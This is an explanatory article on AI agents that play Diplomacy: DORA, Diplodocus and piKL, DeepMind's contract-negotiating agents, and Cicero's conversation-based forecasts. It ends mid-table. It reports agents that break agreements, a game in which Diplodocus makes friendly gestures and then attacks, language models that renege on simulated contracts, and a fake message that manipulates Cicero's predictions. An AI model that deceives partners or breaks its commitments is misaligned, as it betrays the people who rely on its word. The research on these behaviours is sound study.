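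The most relevant comparison is between the sources of the sixteen candidate actions. Anthony and colleagues trained several variants with each source, and the averages were as follows.

| Source of candidate actions | Score against six DipNets | Score against six agents trained by the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Original human imitation model | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Half from each | 21.4% | 15.5% |
| Latest trained network | 13.7% | 14.4% |

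All these agents started from human play. Those that then took candidate moves only from their latest network scored slightly below what equally strong players would when they played with DipNets, although a single DipNet averaged 1.6% against six of them. Continuing to propose human moves made the agents better partners for human-like players. Agents that took half their candidates from human play and half from the latest network also scored slightly higher against the newly trained agents than those that used only the latest network.

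Meta's agent that started from human play shows a similar effect over time. It averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. A variant that also trained the model that proposes its actions did worse, averaging 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. Starting from human play therefore helps, but self-play can gradually undo the benefit. Meta's next agent, Diplodocus, used a penalty throughout training to keep its play close to that of humans.

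### Did DORA learn a model of other players?

DORA predicts other players' actions. Its search produces probabilities for all seven powers, which counts as policy prediction in the sense used here. The researchers designed the system to make these forecasts, and it learned what to predict through self-play. The forecasts evidently work well for other copies of DORA but much less well for people.

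DORA may still have learned something about what other players are trying to do. For instance, its networks might represent that Russia is preparing to attack Turkey, but only when Russia prepares the way DORA would. No published study appears to have examined the inside of DORA's networks to find out. The closest work, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), analyzes language models that play Diplomacy, which are a very different kind of agent.

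In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) studied simpler agents that learned from reward. They trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from one agent's internal network activity which landmark another agent would end up at. The probe was right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It did better than a probe given only the agent's input, so the network's processing had made the information easier to extract.

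Agents trained in the standard way in this experiment also failed with unfamiliar partners. One had gone to the same landmark in 99% of successful games. When two new partners took that landmark and one other, leaving a different one free, the team succeeded at most 5% of the time. The clearest probe results came from agents that had trained with their positions shuffled, and those agents coped well with strangers. In the agents that failed, a probe could do well just by learning each partner's favorite landmark, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can model others' goals and still fail with strangers.

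*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to when such models develop. Its agents cooked soup in the game Overcooked with partners who were fast at some tasks and slow at others. The agents received only the shared reward, yet probes could predict a partner's speeds from the agents' memory, with accuracy improving as a game went on. The probes worked best on agents that had trained with many different partners and could decide which task the partner did. They worked less well on agents that had trained with a single partner, and worst on those that couldn't influence their partners.

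DORA's training resembles these conditions only in part. Its players can influence one another, but they are all versions of the same agent. DORA's networks also receive only the current position, the previous one and the latest orders, so they can't gather evidence about a particular player over a whole game as the Overcooked agents did. DORA is therefore unlikely to model individual players in detail, but it may still represent goals that are visible in the last turn or two.

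Someone could test this by training a probe on the activity of DORA's network when it plays Turkey, to predict, for example, whether Russia will attack Turkey next year. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which found plans inside an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, includes a necessary control. It trains a second probe on the board alone, to check whether a probe could compute the answer without using the network's activity. The experimenter would then have to change the information inside the network and see whether Turkey's orders change. A blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*, describes trying this with two agents in a small grid world. A probe could identify the partner's destination quite reliably after five steps, but when the experimenter inserted a different destination into the agent's network,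 the agent behaved much as before.

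## Diplodocus: assuming that others are both human-like and self-interested

DORA predicted copies of itself well but people badly. Imitation models predict people fairly well but also reproduce their mistakes. Meta's researchers combined the two approaches in a planning algorithm called piKL, which assumes that every player wants a high score but won't stray far from what people usually do. They then trained a no-press agent, Diplodocus, with an extended version of piKL, and it finished first in a tournament with 62 human players.

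### Why copying people is not enough

Imitation models tend to play worse than the people they copy. Jacob and colleagues give the example of Maia, a set of chess networks that each learned from players within a narrow rating range. The strongest learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays below that level except in very fast games, where people have little time to calculate.

Jacob and his co-authors added a search to Maia that looks ahead but stays close to Maia's own predictions. This raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated around 1100. The larger gain for stronger players fits the idea that they plan further ahead. This kind of search only works when players take turns, but piKL applies the same idea to games where everybody moves at once.

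### The modified utility

piKL starts from an anchor policy, a model trained to imitate people. It then assumes that each player chooses a policy to maximize a modified utility:

U(π) = expected score of π − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy, τ is the anchor policy and λ (lambda) is the anchor strength. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ. Each action has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under τ. D is the average of these log ratios, weighted by how often π chooses each action. It is zero if the two policies are identical and large if π often chooses actions that people almost never choose.

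Suppose a neighbor can keep the peace or attack. People in its position keep the peace 80% of the time and attack the other 20%. The neighbor's expected score is 0.10 if it keeps the peace and 0.16 if it attacks. The table compares three policies the neighbor might follow.

| Chance of attack | Expected score | KL divergence | Modified utility, λ = 0.1 | Modified utility, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
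| 20.0% (the anchor) | 0.112 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 31.3% | 0.119 | 0.04 | **0.115** | 0.118 |
| 99.0% | 0.159 | 1.54 | 0.005 | **0.144** |

The figures in bold are the highest any policy can reach for each λ. When λ is 0.1, attacking almost every time would add more to the neighbor's penalty than to its score, so piKL puts the probability of an attack at about 31%. When λ is 0.01, the penalty hardly matters, and the predicted probability rises to about 99%.

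### The update

piKL does not have to search for the best policy by trial and error, because a formula gives it directly. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 paper on Cicero, state it in its simplest form:

probability of *a* is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*) / λ)

where Q(*a*) is the expected score of action *a*. For the neighbor with λ at 0.1, peace gets a weight of 0.8 × exp(1), or 2.17, and attack gets 0.2 × exp(1.6), or 0.99. Dividing 0.99 by the total of 3.16 gives the 31%.

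In the formula, λ is the advantage in expected score that multiplies the odds of an action by e, or about 2.7. The attack's advantage of 0.06 multiplies the anchor's odds of one to four by 1.8 if λ is 0.1, and by about 400 if λ is 0.01.

The expected scores depend on what the other players do, and piKL has to predict them too. It therefore works in rounds. In each round, it calculates every player's expected scores against the current predictions for everyone else and applies the formula. It then averages the result with those of all earlier rounds:

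prediction after round *t* = (*t* − 1)/*t* × previous prediction + 1/*t* × new result

Suppose the neighbor is Germany, and attacking is worth 0.24 to it if France has left the border and 0.08 if France is guarding it. People playing France leave half the time, which gives the average of 0.16 used above. For France, guarding is worth 0.15, while leaving is worth 0.20 if Germany keeps the peace and 0.05 if Germany attacks.

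With λ at 0.1 and both players starting from their anchors, the first round gives a 31% chance of a German attack and a 55% chance that France leaves. France is now slightly more likely to leave, so an attack becomes more attractive, and the formula gives 33% in the second round. Averaging this with the first result gives 32%. The greater risk of attack also makes France less likely to leave, and its average falls to 53%. After many rounds, the predictions settle at about 32% for the attack and 51% for leaving. Each player's policy is then its best option under the modified utility.

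In two-player zero-sum games, Bakhtin and colleagues proved that this kind of procedure converges to the only equilibrium of the modified game. The guarantee is weaker with seven players, as it was for SearchBot's regret matching. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL becomes a version of quantal response equilibrium, an older model in which people make mistakes, but worse ones less often. piKL adds information from human games about which moves, good or bad, people are likely to make.

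### Prediction and strength in Diplomacy

In SearchBot's analysis of Turkey's opening, the imitation model made the army in Smyrna about 2.4 times as likely to move to Constantinople as to Armenia, but search reduced the probability of Constantinople almost to zero. A strong enough anchor would prevent most of this change. If we put Gray and colleagues' figures into the piKL formula with λ at 0.1, the ratio falls only to about 2.2. With λ at 0.001, the probability of Constantinople again falls almost to zero.

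Jacob and his co-authors tested piKL on 226 human no-press games that they had kept out of training. With λ, the penalty for unusual play, set to 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much as that model against six copies of it. With λ at only 0.001, piKL was about 5% stronger than search without an anchor and about 6% better at predicting people's orders.

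In a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL averaged 32.9%, slightly more than the 31.3% for the same kind of agent using regret matching without an anchor. Most of the improvement over SearchBot, which averaged 13.4%, came from better networks.

Jacob and colleagues found that piKL's assumption of self-interest gave no clear gain in accuracy over imitation alone when predicting human orders in Diplomacy, even those of highly rated players. piKL did play more strongly than imitation, without predicting less accurately. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues nevertheless later listed Diplomacy, along with chess and Go, among the games in which piKL models strong players better than imitation does. The assumption may not have improved accuracy because people often depart from their usual play for reasons that a value function doesn't capture, or because the value function was too inaccurate to show which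 departures would benefit them.

### Players who calculate to different degrees

Using a single λ for every player assumes that they are all equally calculating. Diplodocus uses distributional lambda piKL, or DiL-piKL, which replaces the single number with a list of possible values. In each round, the algorithm randomly draws a λ from this list for each player. Bakhtin and his colleagues describe each value as a type of player. A player with a high λ mostly follows human habits, while one with a low λ plays for the highest score.

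During tournament games, Diplodocus drew λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. In the earlier example with fixed scores, the neighbor attacks 31% of the time if its λ is 0.1, 99% if it is 0.01, and almost always if it is lower. Averaged over the four values, the chance of an attack is about 83%. The mixture therefore gives a 17% chance that the neighbor passes up an attack that would benefit it, compared with 1% for a fixed λ of 0.01.

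Every player gets the same list on every turn, so Diplodocus never learns which type a particular player seems to be.

When Diplodocus chooses its own orders, it uses a λ of 0.0001, so it plays almost entirely for score. When it predicts the other players, however, it treats its own λ as another draw from the list because, as Bakhtin and colleagues explain, the others don't know which type they are facing. In effect, the designers built in an assumption that other players expect Diplodocus to be an ordinary member of the population, who may be calculating or may follow habit. This is a very limited representation of the other players' beliefs, because it stays the same whatever Diplodocus has done in the game.

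The researchers used higher values on the first turn, when Diplodocus itself played at 0.01. This made its openings more varied and closer to those people choose.

### Self-play with a human anchor

The researchers also used DiL-piKL to train Diplodocus through reinforcement learning, a combination they call RL-DiL-piKL. The training loop is largely DORA's, but the networks start out trained on human games instead of with random weights, and DiL-piKL replaces regret matching. The anchor stays fixed, so it keeps pulling the agents towards human play however long they train.

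Like SearchBot's blueprint, the anchor imitates the higher-rated players in about 46,000 webDiplomacy games, some with conversation and some without. The researchers left out the default orders that the website enters when a player misses a deadline, so that the model would not learn to imitate absent players.

On each turn of self-play, every copy chooses its orders using a λ drawn at random from the training list, so the networks train on both habitual and calculating play. The value function also learns what positions are worth when the players are competent but still recognizably human. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of stalemate lines, defensive formations that hold only if the defender makes accurate moves. A value function based on pure imitation would undervalue them because the imitated defenders blunder too often.

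The team trained two versions. Diplodocus-Low used λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1 during training, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1. Both used the same four values in the tournament.

### The tournament

The tournament had 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Four agents played 50 games each: both versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and a retrained version of BRBot, the best-response agent. The participants knew every game included an agent but not which player it was. The organizers paid them by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion.

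The researchers ranked participants by Elo, a rating that adjusts for the strength of their opponents. Their version also adjusted for which power each participant had played. A 400-point lead corresponds to roughly ten times the opponent's expected score. The table shows the four agents and the two highest-ranked people among the 43 participants with at least five games.

| Participant | Elo rank | Elo | Average score | Standard error | Games |
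|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% | 4 points | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% | 6 points | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% | 4 points | 50 |
| Second-ranked person | 4 | 138 | 22% | 9 points | 7 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% | 4 points | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% | 3 points | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice DORA's average. Their results show that they played at about the level of the experts in this group, but, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, their lead over the best human players is too small to show that they were better. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, while Diplodocus had trained for the intended schedule.

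### Which parts helped

BRBot is the closest comparison for testing the assumption that other players are self-interested. It trained in the same way as Diplodocus, except that one player in each game always played for score while the other six followed the anchor. Its score of 23% is four points below Diplodocus-High's, a gap no larger than the standard error of either score. The tournament alone therefore can't show that modeling opponents as self-interested worked better than assuming they follow the anchor.

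The researchers had also run games among artificial agents drawn at random from a fixed pool. In these games, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA. Their leads over BRBot and DORA are much larger than the standard errors of about one point. But five of the eight agents in the pool used DiL-piKL, so Diplodocus mostly played opponents that fitted its assumptions.

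Another test examined how the search algorithm's benefit depended on the networks' training. DiL-piKL did little or no better than a search without an anchor when it used networks that had only imitated people, but much better when it used networks from RL-DiL-piKL training. The algorithm was therefore most useful with a value function that had learned from the same kind of play.

Self-play also damaged Diplodocus's predictions of people less than DORA's. As training continued, Diplodocus-High improved against six human-like agents while its predictions of human orders remained accurate. An unanchored agent did far worse on both measures, although it had also started from human play.

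The three experts who reviewed DORA's games also reviewed games by both versions of Diplodocus. Each chose one of the two versions as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak", though they had not seen the same games.

Some of the experts' criticisms fit the way the agent works. One expert noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes abandoning an ally before its friendly signals had produced any benefit. Another found that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it. Diplodocus has the same short memory as SearchBot, so it keeps no explicit record of its alliances or of repeatedly refused offers.

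### A friendly signal, then an attack

In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behavior, Markus Zijlstra describes his games against Diplodocus. Zijlstra is an expert player who later helped develop Cicero. In one game, he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centers, which no-press players often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which Zijlstra took as a friendly sign, and repeatedly ordered its units to support his in holding their positions. These supports had no tactical use, and they seemed to him to mean "I want to work with you". He began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched what he calls "a crippling attack".

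In his other examples, Diplodocus's play also depends on what people will do. As Germany, it often built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Fleets can't do much to defend Germany, so the plan made sense only with a forecast that France wouldn't attack. The forecast was usually right, because most French players thought a naval Germany was no threat to them.

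Dharna and colleagues attribute such strategies to training for average reward. Diplodocus will take a serious risk for a slightly higher average, while an experienced person may prefer a safer, more consistent plan. One of the 2022 reviewers made a similar complaint about Diplodocus-Low's aggression when playing Austria.

The Italian game looks more like deception. Zijlstra's account shows that the supports affected him and that an attack followed, but not why Diplodocus ordered the supports. It is also one player's recollection of a memorable game, and it doesn't include the agent's forecasts from each turn. There are at least three possible explanations for the supports.

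The supports may have been ordinary imitation. People in no-press games often support a neighbor's unit when their own has nothing better to do. If several orders have the same expected score, the anchor determines which one Diplodocus plays, even with a λ of 0.0001. Diplodocus could therefore have copied a friendly habit without predicting that it would help. When Zijlstra later left himself open, the search found and chose a favorable attack. The attack would then have been opportunistic, connected to the earlier supports only because they had made it possible.

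Alternatively, Diplodocus may have learned that such supports tend to make a neighbor defend itself less. It could learn this even though it searches only one turn ahead, because its networks receive the orders since the last movement turn, in an encoding that Gray and colleagues developed for SearchBot. After Italy supports an Austrian army, the support is part of the next position that the value network scores. If the support raises the chance that Austria will leave a center open from 40% to 60%, and an open center is worth an extra five percentage points of score to Italy, the value network could learn to rate the position one point higher. With Diplodocus's λ, an advantage of one hundredth of a point multiplies the odds of an order by 2.7, so one point would be more than enough to make Diplodocus favor the support.

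This would be a learned link between an order and a human response. Diplodocus could have learned it from human games, because the anchor imitates people who respond to support, and self-play could have reinforced it. Diplodocus would need to predict that Austria will leave the center open, but not to represent why.

The remaining possibility is that Diplodocus represented Zijlstra as believing that Italy was friendly, and ordered the supports to create that belief. Only this would be deliberate deception in the ordinary sense. The published design does not rule it out, since a large network could contain such a representation. But Zijlstra's account does not require it, because the learned link would produce the same supports and attack and earn the same reward.

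The link would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could take the position in which Zijlstra exposed himself, remove the Italian supports from the network's input, and check whether the forecast for Austria changes and whether the position's value for Italy falls. If neither number changes, the supports were probably imitation.

Testing for beliefs would be harder. An Austria that had fallen for this trick a few years earlier should be more suspicious, but Diplodocus can't take anything that old into account. At most, it could represent beliefs that it could infer from the position and the latest orders.

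The no-press game also gives an agent little reason to develop a more elaborate model of other players. Everybody sees the same board and the same orders, so players can be wrong about one another's plans but not about what has happened. When players can talk privately, two of them may have heard different things. Cicero, whose anchor also depended on its conversations, had to account for this.

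## DeepMind's contract negotiators: when breaking agreements pays

In restricted-press Diplomacy, which falls between silent play and free conversation, programs negotiate by exchanging formal proposals, as Diplomat and Albert did. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, built agents for a very simple game of this kind and studied what happens when the agents can break their agreements.

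Only AI agents play these games, and they negotiate through contracts instead of natural language. A contract restricts the orders that two players may give on the coming turn. One example in the paper forbids the red player to move from the Ruhr to Burgundy, and requires red to move from Piedmont to Marseille and green to move from Brest to Gascony. The terms are exact, so each player can tell from the orders whether its partner complied.

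The agents play using policy and value networks trained with Anthony and colleagues' method, first on human games and then by reinforcement learning. The value network estimates each player's chance of winning. The DeepMind team kept both networks fixed and wrote the negotiation algorithms by hand.

### How a contract changes a forecast

An agent's forecast for another player starts from the policy network, π. If the two have a contract, the agent gives zero probability to every action the contract forbids and scales up the others until they add up to one:

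probability of *a* under the contract = π(*a*) / (total of π over all permitted actions)

Suppose the network gives Germany a 30% chance of attacking France, a 50% chance of holding and a 20% chance of moving north to Denmark. If France and Germany agree on peace, the chance of an attack falls to zero, and the other two rise to about 71% and 29%.

In the truce example, a contract that nobody can break would raise *p*, the probability that Germany keeps the truce, to one. France could then leave the border and gain a full center. The first DeepMind experiments used binding contracts like this. *Agent Madoff* (2019) explains that players also could not renege on deals in BANDANA, an older framework for Diplomacy programs that negotiate.

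### Two ways to reach an agreement

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of players has only one possible contract, a promise of peace for the coming turn. It bars each player from moving into a province the other occupies, entering or holding a supply center the other owns, or helping another unit do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.

An agent decides whether to propose peace by simulating the next turn repeatedly, with and without the contract, and scoring the resulting positions with the value network. If France's average chance of winning is 15% without the contract and 17% with it, France proposes. France doesn't need to work out whether Germany would benefit, because Germany makes its own calculation.

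The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more detailed contracts, which specify every order that both players will give. Each player may propose one contract to each of the others. It then chooses one contract from all those it has made or received, and two players have an agreement only if they choose the same one. (A player can also indicate that it would accept either its own proposal or its partner's.)

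A player can make only one agreement per turn, so if France proposes something that mostly benefits France, Germany will probably choose another player's offer. France therefore has to predict what Germany will accept.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The agents make this prediction with the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory for choosing a deal that both sides have reason to accept. It considers only deals that leave both players better off than no deal, and picks the one with the highest product of the two players' gains:

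(France's value with the deal − its value without one) × (Germany's value with the deal − its value without one)

Suppose that without a deal France has a 15% chance of winning and Germany has a 10% chance. France is considering three contracts.

| Contract | France's chance | Germany's chance | Gains in percentage points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11% | 10 and 1 | 10 |
| B | 20% | 15% | 5 and 5 | **25** |
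| C | 17% | 19% | 2 and 9 | 18 |

France proposes contract B, although A would be better for France and both A and C have a larger total gain. Choosing the highest product favors balanced deals, which the other side is more likely to accept, and never selects a deal if another would be better for both players. The choice also doesn't depend on the units. If we doubled all of Germany's values, every product would double and B would still have the highest.

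Germany's value without a deal with France depends on its other options. Suppose Germany could raise its chance to 14% by making a deal with England. Contract A would then be worse for Germany than the deal with England, B would have a product of 5 × 1 = 5, and C would have a product of 2 × 5 = 10. France should then propose C, even though nothing has changed on the board between France and Germany.

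The agents estimate these alternatives by simulating negotiations among all the players. They start with the value each player could expect without any deals. For each pair of players, they then find the deal that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over their no-deal values. They raise each player's no-deal value to reflect what it could get from another partner, and repeat the process. An agent thus predicts which deals the other players might make, as well as which orders they might give.

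Diplomacy has too many possible contracts to evaluate them all, so the agent samples actions for itself and a potential partner from the policy network. It keeps the ones that score best on a weighted sum of the two players' values and considers every pairing of those. In these games, the agent has an unusual advantage in predicting the other negotiators, because they use the same algorithm and networks.

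### The benefit of negotiating

The researchers first placed negotiating agents in games with agents that had the same networks but could not communicate. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often with Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often with Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game. Agreeing on exact orders helped more than agreeing on peace, though a different kind of contract might have improved the Mutual Proposal results.

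The ratios make each negotiator's benefit look larger than it is. If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as a lone silent agent, and the win rates add up to 100%, each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent agent about 6.3%. An equal share would be 14.3%. The negotiators gain little because they mostly compete with one another, while the silent agent wins less than half an equal share.

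### Agents that break contracts

Diplomacy's actual rules don't make agreements binding, so the team also wrote two kinds of agent that make contracts exactly as the honest negotiators do but may break them.

The Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if it had made no contracts. It ignores its partner's promises as well as its own, so its plans don't account for a neighbor's promise not to attack. It still won significantly more often than honest negotiators, which kept their promises and planned as if it would too.

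The Conditional Deviator forecasts its partner's orders by assuming the partner will keep its promise. It then compares its best action overall with its best action that keeps all its contracts. It breaks a contract even if doing so would raise its chance of winning only from 20% to 20.5%. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as honest negotiators. A single agent that won three times as often as each of its six opponents would win a third of all games.

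Neither deviator makes a contract in order to break it. When a Conditional Deviator proposes peace to Germany, it calculates the value of peace assuming both sides will comply. It considers attacking only when it chooses its orders, though to Germany the result could look exactly like a planned betrayal. An agent designed to deceive would look for promises that might persuade Germany to leave a center undefended, but neither deviator does this.

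The Conditional Deviator also can't account for later punishment for breaking a contract, because its value network was trained on games without contracts and wasn't updated afterwards. The honest negotiators have a related weakness because they treat a partner as certain to keep its contract, however many it has already broken.

### Agents that respond to a broken contract

The defensive agents keep a simple record of who has broken a contract with them. SearchBot and Diplodocus keep no such record, and Cicero lacks a long-term model of whom it can trust. Until a partner breaks a contract, the defensive agents behave just like the honest negotiators, so they keep the benefits of cooperating with one another.

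After a player breaks a contract with a Binary Negotiator, the negotiator makes no agreements with that player for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and eliminated it in some mixes of players. However, deviators could still win more often when the game had few Binary Negotiators.

A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to reduce the offender's chance of winning. It chooses the action with the highest value of

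own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning,

where α sets how much it cares about punishment. The researchers used α = 1. Suppose Germany has broken a contract with France. One French action would give France a 20% chance of winning and Germany 18%, while another would give France 19% and Germany 12%. Their scores are 2 and 7, so France chooses the second action and gives up one percentage point to cost Germany six.

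When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents. The earlier experiments differed only in how the other players reacted to a broken contract, so this is good evidence that breaking contracts had helped these agents win because nobody punished them for it.

Only the player whose contract was broken punishes the betrayer. If Germany betrays France, England doesn't treat Germany any differently. Human players can warn one another about a dishonest neighbor, which could make betrayal less worthwhile, though they can also spread false accusations.

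### Learning when to break a contract

A deviator might do better against Sanctioning Agents if it chose carefully when to start breaking agreements. The researchers tested this with the Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until two conditions hold on the same turn, then behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

The agent breaks its contracts only when doing so raises its chance of winning by more than some threshold and the threat of retaliation is below a second threshold. It measures this threat as the smaller of two numbers: its strongest contract partner's chance of winning after the betrayal, and the combined chance of all the players other than itself and that partner.

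Suppose that after a betrayal the deviator would have a 50% chance of winning, its strongest partner 10% and the other players combined 40%. The threat is 10%, because the partner is too weak to do much damage. If the deviator would have 30%, the partner 60% and the others combined 10%, the threat is also 10%, because the partner is so far ahead of the other players that it probably has good reason to attack the deviator anyway. If the deviator would have 30%, the partner 35% and the others combined 35%, the threat is 35%, and betrayal could create a dangerous enemy.

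The researchers tried a grid of values for the two thresholds and ran over 40,000 games for each combination. In every game, one Learned Deviator played against six Sanctioning Agents. The best settings gave these results.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
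| Average length of games with a broken contract, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of games with a broken contract that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Winning 1.7% more often means winning about 14.5% of games, compared with just under 14.3% for each Sanctioning Agent. Luck alone could produce a gap this small over 40,000 games. Even the best timing the researchers found for breaking an agreement gained very little against players who punish betrayal.

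The Learned Deviator won more than half the games in which it broke a contract, but betrayal may not explain all of those wins. It waited until the gain was large and the threat of retaliation was weak, and a player in that position may already be winning.

### What the researchers wrote and what the search found

The designers determined most of the behavior in these experiments. They decided what terms the contracts could contain, how agents would evaluate them, which agents would break them and how the others would respond. They also chose the two conditions for the Learned Deviator and programmed it to be honest until both were met. The search found only the two threshold values. Learning also shaped the networks that the agents use to predict orders and evaluate positions.

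Kramár and colleagues find it striking that people sometimes follow the same strategy, keeping their promises until a crucial betrayal late in the game. The designers built in the pattern of honesty followed by betrayal, but not its late timing. An agent set to require little gain and tolerate heavy retaliation would have betrayed early, but the search discarded such settings because they won less often. The researchers suggest that Diplomacy rewards betrayal when the victim can no longer respond.

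*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) relied more on learning. Its agents played a simpler game and learned through reinforcement learning to sign contracts and keep them, because breaking a contract brought a negative reward. The training procedure still sometimes had to force agents to sign, because otherwise they would not have discovered that partners could keep their contracts and that signing could be worthwhile.

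The Sanctioning Agents did not learn to punish, and they might stop if they could learn. In the earlier example, punishing Germany lowers France's chance of winning by a percentage point and doesn't undo the betrayal. Punishment is useful mainly as a deterrent, so an agent that simply maximized its chance of winning from each position would have little reason to carry it out. The team found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one, because agents could gain by occasionally breaking contracts or by no longer punishing others when doing so hurt their own chances too much. In their summary of the research, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) warn that such incentives could gradually erode cooperation and suggest that reputations or repeated games against the same players might help.

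Outside enforcement is another solution, though Diplomacy's rules don't provide it. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models negotiate contracts in a different game, where software could carry out the agreed transfers automatically. They found that these contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

Language models can also betray their partners late, as the Learned Deviator does, without being programmed to. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tested three models that were told to maximize their own payoff in simulated supply contracts. Their partners were programs that kept a contract unless the model broke it first. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving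 all the goods. Across models and roles, the rate ranged from 16% to 90%. It fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the researchers told models not to break contracts first or said that they would deal with the same partner again. In one-shot games, where partners can't retaliate later, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) found that language models departed from the action announced for them in 56.6% of scenarios.

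### From contracts to conversation

Breaking a contract is easy to define in the DeepMind games, because it means giving an order the contract forbids. In conversation, Germany might tell France that it will "probably" stay out of Burgundy, or that it will help as long as Russia remains quiet. If Germany then attacks, France has to decide whether Germany lied, changed its mind or meant something different. The Sanctioning Agents never have to make this judgment, and their permanent punishment could be a bad response to a misunderstanding.

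The contracts also cover only the next turn. Two agents can renew their peace every turn, but they can't promise to share the Balkans or to remain allies until 1905. They also can't exchange information about anyone else's plans. For example, Germany can't falsely warn France that England is about to attack.

Playing with people would raise further problems. The networks had nothing like Diplodocus's anchor to keep their play human-like, and the researchers did not test the negotiators with human partners. A deal that looks good to both artificial players may depend on a follow-up that a person wouldn't expect. People also vary in how readily they punish betrayal: some might forgive it, while others might sacrifice their whole game for revenge. The thresholds that worked against six identical Sanctioning Agents might therefore work poorly against people.

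A player who can talk can also mislead others without breaking an agreement. Suppose England asks Germany about its plans, and Germany gives a vague answer and then attacks. Germany has made no promise, so other players would find nothing to punish even in a complete record of broken contracts.

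## How Cicero predicts players from the board and the conversation

Cicero, Meta's agent for full-press Diplomacy, has to forecast other players' orders from ordinary conversation. No contracts bind the players, so they can still submit any order after making a promise.

Cicero's planner uses the board and the messages to predict what each of the other six players will do and to choose Cicero's own orders. It adapts Diplodocus's algorithm, DiL-piKL, which predicts that players will seek a high score while staying close to an anchor policy. The planner runs again whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero submits the latest orders at the end of the turn.

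### An anchor that depends on the conversation

Cicero's anchor is a language model that takes the conversation as input along with the board and recent orders, which were the only inputs to Diplodocus's anchor. To make it, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) trained BART-large, a pretrained language model, first to write Diplomacy messages and then to predict the orders people gave after their conversations (*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

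The input holds up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can include messages from earlier turns. Cicero's forecast for Turkey can therefore depend on a betrayal three years ago, which SearchBot's could not, as long as a message that mentions it still fits in the input.

The planner samples 30 sets of orders for each player from this anchor. Sampling from a language model is slow and might miss moves that are unusual but good. The planner therefore draws up to 1,024 more samples from a faster network that doesn't take the conversation as input, and keeps the 30 most likely under that network. Of the 60 candidates, the 35 with the highest probability under the anchor go on to the next stage.

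An agent that simply follows an anchor of this kind is easy to fool. In one test position, the model gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway, a natural continuation of its opening. The researchers then added a message from Russia that read, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" Although England had made no such agreement, the model now gave an 85% chance of a convoy to Belgium. Brown and colleagues suggest that people usually write such messages only after a real agreement, so the model had learned that the thanks and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the company's announcement of the agent, gives a similar example in which a player congratulates Cicero on agreeing to leave Paris.

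DiL-piKL limits the damage by also accounting for what each player would gain. For Germany, the neighbor in the Diplodocus example, peace is worth 0.10 and attacking is worth 0.16. Before any messages, the anchor probabilities are 0.8 for peace and 0.2 for an attack. Germany then sends a reassuring message. If players who write such messages attack only 2% of the time, the anchor probabilities become 0.98 and 0.02.

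| Chance of a German attack | Before the message | After the message |
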